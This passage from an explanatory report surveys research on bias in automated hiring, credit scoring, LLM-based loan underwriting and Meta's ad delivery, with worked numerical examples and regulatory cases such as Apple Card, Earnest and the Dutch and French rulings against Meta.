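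The results for sex also need careful interpretation. Women averaged 6.72 for adverts with assertive wording ("competitive", "decisive") and 7.53 for adverts with cooperative wording, while men's scores changed little. But women scored only 0.13 points below men for the assertive adverts, and 0.42 points above them for the cooperative ones.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for men. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by $756 to $2,715 (0.98% to 2.82%). Differences by race depended much more on the model.

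The versions differed in title, pronouns and a clause about affiliations as well as in name. The descriptions also followed stereotypes, so a woman might be an "understanding" people manager and a man a "technical" lead. To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions on 300 résumés and tested four of the models again. The "male" descriptions raised the estimate every time. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect the kind of work described, which an employer could regard as relevant to pay.

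### Why the tests disagree

The results depend partly on what the model is asked. Gerszberg and colleagues gave the same models the same résumés and asked how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them. Women generally did better on the first two questions, but five of the seven models offered them less money. The pay gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that the models overcompensate when a question looks like a test of bias. Another possibility is that models draw on what men and women actually earn when they suggest a salary, whereas developers train them to be careful with direct questions about hiring.

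Both of the 2026 studies that seem most at odds tested GPT-4o-mini. In Gao and colleagues' test, it favoured women for callbacks by 1.85 points. In Keita and colleagues' main experiment, it estimated men's salaries $899 higher when acting as an ordinary recruiter. When the descriptions were the same for both sexes, the salary difference was no longer statistically significant and slightly favoured women. The studies' different cues can therefore explain much of the apparent contradiction for this model, and the fact that one asked about callbacks and the other about salaries may explain the rest.

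A gap that is small with a minimal prompt can grow when the prompt resembles real use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic hiring details to the prompt and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, as Keita and colleagues report. Simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working in that setting.

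*The audit decides the verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name, with 36 comparisons fixed in advance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) reports that none of the 36 showed a significant difference after correction. Whether the model rated candidates one by one or ranked them against each other affected the results about as much as who the candidates were. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests models that act on applications, measured demographic effects of only 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated answers to the same request. Its name lists also fail to isolate race for Hispanic candidates.

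The results for hiring decisions by sex are the most consistent. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one study in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and another in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. For race, the direction of bias varies with the model, the method and the group. An experiment with hiring emails found that models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, a bias that a test with only Black and white names could not have detected.

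### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how much protection this review gives in an experiment with 528 people recruited online.

Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and one was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more men from one group than the other. The recommendations came from a simulated AI, whose moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in the embedding models. For well-paid jobs, participants chose as follows.

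| Recommendations | White share of recommendations | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted slightly when the recommendations were completely one-sided, but otherwise reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Even those who called the recommendations poor or unimportant changed their choices in some conditions. Taking an unconscious-bias test beforehand seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

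The participants were not working recruiters, and they lost nothing by following the software's advice because the main candidates were equally qualified. A recruiter might overrule the software for a clearly better candidate. The biases in the experiment were also far larger than those Gao and colleagues measured. But a smaller bias would be harder to catch, because a reviewer looking at a handful of candidates could not notice a two-point gap that takes thousands of pairs to detect.

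## Credit: scores, prices and loan decisions

Public records are better for lending than for hiring. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, American mortgage lenders report applications, their decisions and their reasons for refusing. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites the official figures for 2023. For conventional home purchase loans, lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants, 12.0% of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% of Asian applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.834 ÷ 0.942 = 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule, although they were nearly three times as likely to be refused as non-Hispanic white applicants.

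Differences in applicants' finances explain part of this gap. A study by Stephen Popick of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, adjusted for them. It still found refusal rates 2 to 3 percentage points higher for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, according to CU Times' *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022).

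### From application to price

A lender usually starts with a credit score. Credit bureaus keep a file on each borrower, with past and current loans, balances and missed payments, and a scoring model uses the file to predict the chance of default. The industry normally converts that chance into points like this:

score = a + b × log(odds of repaying)

On an invented scale, a credit score of 600 might mean that ten people repay for every one who defaults, with the odds of repayment doubling every 40 points. A score of 640 would then mean odds of 20 to 1, or a default risk of 4.8%, and 680 would mean 40 to 1, or 2.4%.

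The lender combines the score with other facts, such as the applicant's income and existing debts and the size of the loan compared with the value of the home. It approves applicants above a cut-off. The price of the loan typically depends on risk too. According to MIT Sloan, a lower credit score and a smaller down payment both raise the interest rate on a mortgage, and Black home buyers typically have lower scores and make smaller down payments.

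Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Keeping Fintech Fair* explains that US law bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex or marital status, among other traits. Gaps between groups can still arise at every step. A credit file may contain too little information, or record the effects of earlier disadvantage. The score may predict less accurately for one group. A cut-off can lead a lender to approve one applicant and reject another with nearly the same score. A lender may also charge more to customers who are unlikely to shop around, whatever their risk.

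### Unequal scores, and what they predict

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. They compared credit scores with later delinquency, meaning being at least 90 days late on a payment.

| | Average score, 2020 | Later delinquent, among people aged 35–42 with a score of 650 |
|---|---|---|
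| Black | 621 | 61% |
| White | 719 | 47% |
| Asian | 746 | 39% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 630 | 54% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 740 | 43% |

The score is therefore not calibrated by race or class. It is too generous to Black borrowers and to people from poor families, the reverse of what its critics usually expect. But when Bakker and colleagues compared people with the same later repayment record, they still found gaps in their scores, so a reliable Black borrower tends to score lower than an equally reliable white one. (This is the conflict between calibration and error rates that divided the two sides over COMPAS.)

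In 2022, the company behind the score reported that the score showed no racial bias. Its analysts had estimated borrowers' race from their ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result with ZIP codes, but the gap appeared when they used each person's recorded race. They also note that a 2024 version of a study by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found no such gap among mortgage applicants, a narrower group.

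Most of the difference in scores comes from missed payments early in adulthood. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of white people had a recent delinquency on file, most often an unpaid phone, television or utility bill that had gone to a debt collector. Lower incomes account for only about 15% of that gap, and income and wealth together for at most about a third. Growing up in a place where people repay their debts made children more likely to repay as adults, even if they did not earn more.

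### Why thin files cost good borrowers loans

A credit score can be right on average for a group and still be inaccurate for individuals in it. Suppose that in each of two groups, true creditworthiness averages 600 points with a standard deviation of 100. A lender wants to approve everyone whose true creditworthiness is at least 650, but sees only a score, which equals true creditworthiness plus a random error. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 50 points in the first group and 110 in the second.

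A sensible lender does not take the score at face value. Someone who scores far above average has probably been lucky as well as creditworthy, so the best estimate lies between the score and the average:

estimate = 600 + w × (score − 600), where w = 100² ÷ (100² + error²)

The weight w is 0.80 for the first group and 0.45 for the second.

| | Accurate scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the error | 50 | 110 |
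| Lender's estimate for someone who scores 700 | 680 | 645 |
| Score needed for approval | 662.5 | 710.5 |
| Chance of approval if true value is 700 | 77% | 46% |

The lender approves one person who scores 700 and refuses another with the same score. It needs no prejudice to do this, and it doesn't have to know which group they belong to if it can see that one file contains less information. Noise can also increase approvals. If the cut-off were 550, below the average, the lender would approve more of the group with noisy scores, including more people it should refuse.

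Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimated the ratio of 110 to 50 for minority and non-minority mortgage applicants in *How Costly is Noise?*. They used credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying.

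Blattner and Nelson measured accuracy by how often a credit score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. The scores were 7% less accurate for minority applicants and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants. Accuracy rose from 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file to 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

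A single lapse can also do disproportionate harm to the score of a borrower with little credit history. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, Blattner says that one default several years ago "may not tell much about the future".

Blattner and Nelson trained their own credit models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They tried training a separate model for each group, then giving smaller groups more weight, but neither reduced the difference in accuracy between groups by much. About half of that difference came from the credit files, because disadvantaged applicants had fewer accounts, shorter histories or more past defaults. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not help, and the researchers suspect that disadvantaged borrowers' less stable incomes make their first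 default harder to predict.

They then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally accurate for everyone. The gap in approval rates shrank by up to half, and nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been wrong to refuse. The simulation depends on assumptions about how lenders decide, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. The results suggest that lenders need more information about these borrowers, such as a record of their bank transactions. Refusing them a loan prevents them from building a repayment record that would provide some of that information.

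### More accurate models, unevenly shared gains

Where credit files contain useful information, machine learning can extract more of it than older methods. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgage data. The machine-learning models predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from them.

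In an invented example of this, a simple model gives 200 borrowers, 100 each from groups A and B, the same 10% default risk, and they all pay the same rate. A more flexible model correctly separates them into one half with a 4% risk and another with a 16% risk. The low-risk half contains 70 borrowers from group A and 30 from group B. If prices follow risk, most of group A now pays less and most of group B pays more. The new prices match each person's risk more closely, and the average risk is still 10%.

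A flexible model could widen price gaps in two ways. It might find real patterns in how debts, income and other facts combine to affect default, or it might infer borrowers' race from those facts and use it as a predictor. Fuster and colleagues attributed most of the increase to the real patterns, so hiding race more thoroughly would have prevented little of it.

### Prices at online and traditional lenders

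A price gap could reflect a gap in risk. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examines mortgages for which risk to the lender could not be the reason. Many American lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that take over the risk of default. These companies base their charge for that risk mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers match on both and one pays a higher rate, the lender is not being compensated for extra risk.

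Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a public agency. Bartlett and colleagues estimated that the higher rates cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

Online lenders never meet their customers, but the study's published results show smaller price gaps for them only on some loans. Their gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. A 2019 draft of the study had put online lenders' gaps about 40% below those of face-to-face lenders. It also found that online lenders did not discriminate when deciding whom to refuse. The draft suggested that lenders charge more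 where competition is weak or borrowers compare fewer offers, and a pricing program can do that as well as a loan officer can.

According to Popick's figures, reported by CU Times, Black borrowers paid more than similar white borrowers on a 30-year, $200,000 purchase loan: $1,583 more if the loan was conventional and $542 more if the FHA insured it. These sums include fees and cover all 30 years, in present-day value.

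A much larger gap opens after the lender has set the price. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, found that Black and Hispanic white borrowers paid interest rates more than half a percentage point above those of white borrowers, or over $1,000 a year on a balance of $200,000. The gap arose mainly because white borrowers were more likely to refinance or move when rates fell. Most of it would have remained even if every borrower had started on the same rate, so a lender that priced new loans identically could still end up with customers paying different rates by race.

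### Apple Card: equal rules and unequal couples

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got a card and set the credit limits. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, said his limit was ten times his wife's. Other couples reported similar experiences, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

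The department published its findings in March 2021, after analysing data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. It found no unlawful discrimination against women, either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Goldman Sachs's model did not use applicants' sex, and women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. In the cases people had complained about, the bank could cite differences in income, debt, credit history or missed payments. The department did criticise poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

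The card had no joint accounts at first, and the bank assessed each spouse separately, though many of the couples had assumed that people who share their finances should get the same limit. A couple might own a house together and pay every bill from one account, but have the mortgage and the oldest credit card in the husband's name. The wife might be only an authorised user of that card, meaning she can spend on it but does not owe the debt. His file would show twenty years of large debts repaid, while hers would show very little, even though half the money used to repay them was hers.

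A model that scores these two files by the same rule will give him a higher limit. This would not count as discrimination in the regulator's comparison, which matches women with men who have similar files. That comparison can show whether the bank treated similar files alike, but not why a wife's file is thinner than her husband's. The couples were right that two people with the same money had received very different credit, and the regulator could still be right that the bank had broken no law. The card's procedure was neutral and, on the evidence, so was its aim, but it had unequal effects within those households.

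Averages over 400,000 people also cannot show that every individual limit was sensible. A twentyfold gap may have been a mistake for reasons unrelated to sex, but customers could not tell whether it was, because the bank had trouble explaining its decisions.

### Earnest: judging applicants by their college

The student lender Earnest also used a model that left out the protected attribute, but it agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement that Andrea Joy Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts, announced in July 2025. One input to its model for refinancing student loans was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Campbell alleged that using this rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or to get worse terms.

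Suppose two nurses have the same salary, debts and credit score, but one went to a college where 4% of borrowers default and the other to a college where 12% do. Earnest's model marks down the second nurse because other people from the same college defaulted more often. Black and Hispanic students are overrepresented at colleges with high default rates, so the college works as a proxy for race. The rate might still help predict default, so the legal question is whether that benefit justifies the burden on Black and Hispanic applicants, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served Earnest about as well.

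This case differs from Apple Card partly because of whose record the model used. Goldman Sachs could explain a low limit by something in the applicant's own finances, but a borrower assessed on their college's default rate cannot improve that rate, however reliably they repay.

Campbell also alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact, trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff, and gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Until 2023, she said, it automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Earnest agreed to set up written controls on its use of AI, test its models for unfair gaps and report to her office. No court ruled on the allegations, and the settlement does not give the size of the racial gap. State cases like this one have become more important since a 2026 US rule ended disparate-impact liability in federal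 credit regulation.

### Language models as underwriters

The first experiments with language models in lending included each applicant's race in the information given to the model. In 2024 Donald Bowen and three colleagues made 6,000 applications from 1,000 real mortgage records by varying the applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. A 2025 experiment by Thomas Cook and Sophia Kazinnik also stated race, and Agarwal and colleagues report that it found larger racial gaps than lenders have historically shown.

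A real lender would not put race on the form, so Agarwal and colleagues tested a proxy, the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. They took real applications from five states, all refused by lenders and all for homes in neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They matched each neighbourhood to a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. Four small open models then each judged both versions of the application, one for each neighbourhood, with the same income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio. There were 8,373 pairs.

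The researchers tried four prompts. In the first, they gave no instruction about fairness. In the others, they told the model to obey fair lending law, to ignore the neighbourhood, or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows the extra refusals for minority neighbourhoods, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Gap in refusal rates, in points | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
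|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% of their counterparts in white neighbourhoods. Extra training on financial text did not remove the problem from the Open-Finance model. Unlike in Bowen's experiment, no instruction worked for all four models. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format on which the models had been trained, which may have weakened the instructions.

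Mistral looks almost fair in the table, but the reasons it gave for refusing applications differed by neighbourhood. The models had to choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report. When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the versions set in white neighbourhoods. An applicant told that their debts are too high can pay some off or dispute the figure, but an applicant told "other" has nothing to correct or challenge. US rules also require lenders to state specific reasons.

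Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% in their white counterparts, though the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited inadequate collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods in 13 of the 15 combinations, even though the loan-to-value ratio was the same. The model may have predicted that homes there would be harder to resell. Human lenders, by contrast, cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, though they cite "other" more often.

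Telling the models to be fair made disparities in their vague answers more common. With no instruction, they answered "other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. With the instruction to obey the law, they did so in 35.

The audit probably overstates what would happen at a lender. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage, which is a far plainer cue than an address, and a lender would have little reason to include it. The prompt also left out credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models had little other information on which to base a decision. The results might also differ with larger commercial models, which lenders are more likely to buy, or if a person checked the output.

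There is little evidence so far that lenders let language models approve or refuse loans. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024. Of those, 63% relied on outside products for work that included sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. "AI" in such surveys covers conventional scoring models as well as language models, and some uses, such as reading payslips, do not involve deciding who gets a loan. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae have nonetheless issued rules, in December 2025 and April 2026, requiring lenders to document and oversee the AI systems they use.

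## Content ranking and the delivery of adverts

Many people hear of jobs, homes and courses through adverts on social media, where the platform decides who sees each one. People seldom apply for something they have never heard of, so bias in who sees an advert can affect who applies. An impact ratio calculated from an employer's applications would miss any such bias, because the records don't include people who never applied.

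### How feeds and ad auctions rank

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so its software ranks them separately for each user. It typically predicts how likely the user is to respond to a post in various ways, then adds the predictions together, giving some responses more weight. Suppose a platform counts a reply as worth ten likes:

score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

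Suppose a platform ranks posts by their predicted likes and replies, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30. A political argument with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.45 and ranks higher. The formula contains no term for politics, but equal weights for likes and replies would have put the photo first.

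Adverts get into the feed through an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how this works at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Whenever there is room to show someone an advert, Meta gives each competing advert a total value for that person:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

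The estimated action rate is the chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Advertisers generally set only a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. They never see the bids, the predictions or the quality scores.

An invented example shows how this can affect an advert aimed equally at both sexes. A garage wants to hire a mechanic and targets 10,000 men and 10,000 women. It bids $2 per click for everyone, and its advert has a quality score of 0.01. Meta's model predicts that 3% of the men and 2% of the women would click. The strongest rival advert's total value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.08.

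| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total value of the garage's advert | 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07 | 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Chance of beating the strongest rival | 75% | 25% |
| People who see the advert | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Clicks | 225 | 50 |

If everyone had seen the advert, women would have made up 40% of those who clicked (200 out of 500). Instead, they make up 25% of the people who see it and 18% of those who click. The garage did not ask for this imbalance, and the auction applied the same formula to everyone.

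Rival advertisers can produce a similar gap even when both sexes are equally interested. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker examined an advert for careers in science and technology. The advertiser meant it to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it because other advertisers pay more to reach young women. If the women in the garage example were as likely to click as the men, but the adverts competing for them were worth 0.01 more, 7,500 men and 5,000 women would see the advert.

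### Audits of job, housing and college adverts

Critics first focused on the options that platforms gave advertisers. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. After civil rights organisations sued, Facebook stopped advertisers in the United States from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. It has since restricted targeting in Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories.

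Those restrictions do not cover ad delivery, in which the platform chooses which users see an advert within the audience the advertiser picked. Delivery is difficult to study from outside. Researchers can buy adverts, but they get only summary reports, without the scores that decided each auction. A lopsided audience for a single advert also proves little, since more men than women may have been online that day.

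Auditors adapt the paired test by running two adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Any difference in who sees them must then come from how the platform's software responds to the adverts themselves.

Measuring delivery by race takes an extra step because Meta does not report the race of the people who see an advert. Some US states publish voter records that include race. A researcher can use them to build an audience with white voters only from one set of media markets, such as the area around Charlotte, and Black voters only from another, such as the area around Raleigh. Meta does report where people saw the advert, so the researcher can infer their race from their location.

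Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced paired adverts in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). Adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Housing adverts with the same targeting reached audiences that ranged from about 51% to more than 72% Black.

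*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), by Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann, compared adverts for jobs that required the same qualifications at companies whose workforces differed by sex. This addressed a possible objection that lumber and supermarket jobs require different skills, so an advert for one may be more useful to men. One pair of adverts sought delivery drivers for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for the grocery service Instacart, where more are women. Facebook delivered the Domino's advert to a larger share of men, a skew that a difference in qualifications could not explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

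The same team later paired adverts for for-profit colleges with adverts for public ones in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024). Black students make up 25% of students at American for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The researchers chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that grades and distance should matter little to the people who saw the adverts.

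| For-profit college | Black share of students | Public college | Black share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | Colorado State University | 7% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | Fort Hays State University | 2% |
| Monroe College | 42% | Arizona State University | 7% |

Meta showed the for-profit college's advert to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three pairs. Those adverts used neutral images, and the skew grew when the researchers used the kind of images that the colleges use. The researchers also tested adverts for three colleges whose recruitment or marketing had drawn legal scrutiny, and Meta again showed them to relatively more Black users.

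The job audits found a disadvantage for the group that missed the advert, but here the harm may come from seeing it. Imana and colleagues cite evidence that graduates of for-profit colleges, which spend heavily on advertising, may do poorly financially. The researchers suspect that Meta's software learned from past behaviour. If such colleges have long recruited Black students, and Black users have therefore interacted with them more, the model may predict that other Black users will too. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Meta can inspect the predictions.

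The campaign group Global Witness ran a simpler test in the United Kingdom. It posted real job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex and recorded who saw them.

| Job advertised | Audience |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |

Tests in other countries gave similar results. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for adverts for stereotypically male jobs, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for adverts for stereotypically female jobs.

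Facebook told Global Witness that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This is a claim to have a neutral aim, and it may be true. More men than women probably want to be mechanics. But the test did not measure interest, so it cannot show how much of the 96% reflects what users want and how much comes from the auction exaggerating a smaller difference, as it did in the garage example. The average interest of other women is also irrelevant to a woman who would have applied.

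Global Witness also submitted job adverts that openly excluded women or people over 55. Facebook asked for confirmation that the adverts complied with its rules on discrimination, then approved them. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them.

### Findings by the Dutch and French equality bodies

Together with women's rights groups, Global Witness took its results to regulators. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender (disparate impact, in American terms) when showing job adverts to Dutch users.

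The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning. Showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta has to provide it without discriminating. The institute accepted that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove and did not. It also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and correct what it finds, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

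The burden of proof mattered because the complainants, who had no access to the algorithm, could show who had seen the adverts but not why. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, for CNN, that Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not dispute that this could promote stereotyping. Unlike most of the hiring and credit models described earlier, the system could therefore use gender directly.

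The Dutch decision is not legally binding. Experts told Dotto that a court would have to consider it if the case went further, and the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker said it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. Meta declined to comment on the ruling. In 2023 it had pointed out that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, but this does not answer a complaint about how the adverts are delivered.

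France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the watchdog found Meta's system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender, and called this indirect discrimination. The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to say how, but it cannot fine a company that refuses. In the version carried by NDTV, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

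The three months ran out in January 2026. In an interview that October for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants, called the decision a precedent but described no court case or change to the algorithm since. Bannor also said that the institute had not found age discrimination, although the complainants' tests suggested that Facebook showed some adverts more to certain age groups. Meta had argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

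### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In the United States, Meta agreed to change how it delivers adverts after the Justice Department accused it of discrimination in housing adverts. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids while an advert is running. It introduced the system for housing adverts in 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit adverts.

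The system compares two proportions for each group, as the 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues explains. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that people in the target audience saw in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular advert. An impression is one showing of an advert to one person, so someone who sees it three times accounts for three. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

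variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The variance is roughly the share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the eligible ratios. If men and women in the garage's audience normally see equal numbers of adverts, both eligible ratios are 0.5. The delivery ratios were 0.75 and 0.25, so the variance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

Meta uses the gender that people state on their profiles and estimates their race from surname and ZIP code. When the variance is too high, the system raises or lowers the advert's bids. The component that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not any individual's race or gender. It predicts which adjustment would bring the proportions closer.

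The settlement required that, among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% have a variance by gender of no more than 10% and 81% meet the same limit for estimated race. A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, paid it and supplied the figures it checked. Guidehouse could recalculate the variances but could not see Meta's internal data, and it received no information on costs.

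Three different adjustments would bring the variance in the garage example down to zero.

| | Bid for men | Bid for women | Men who see it | Women who see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $2.00 | $2.00 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| Raise women's bid | $2.00 | $3.00 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Adjust both | $1.67 | $2.50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Lower men's bid | $1.33 | $2.00 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The last option takes the advert away from 5,000 men without benefiting any women. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down. The settlement's targets did not rule it out, and raising women's bids would cost the garage more.

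### What the system changed, and what it cost

Imana and colleagues point to two other weaknesses in the targets. The targets count impressions rather than people, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. They also treat all adverts above the minimum size alike, so Meta could meet them while leaving out the biggest campaigns. In the researchers' sample of political adverts, which had 1.3 billion impressions, leaving out the largest 19% of adverts, as the target for race would allow, would exempt 78.9% of the impressions. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this.

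They then tested the system by running each advert twice, once declared to Meta as a housing advert, which switches the system on, and once undeclared. Because Meta can reject an undeclared housing advert, they used adverts for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20. Six adverts, two attributes and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

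The variance by race fell from above 10% in all 18 pairs without the system to below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Gender gaps were mostly small even without the system, at less than 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

Part of this success comes from how the researchers measured it. They could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts that had the system switched on. Those adverts were bound to lie fairly close to their own average. But the change in the audience does not depend on that estimate. The hair product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

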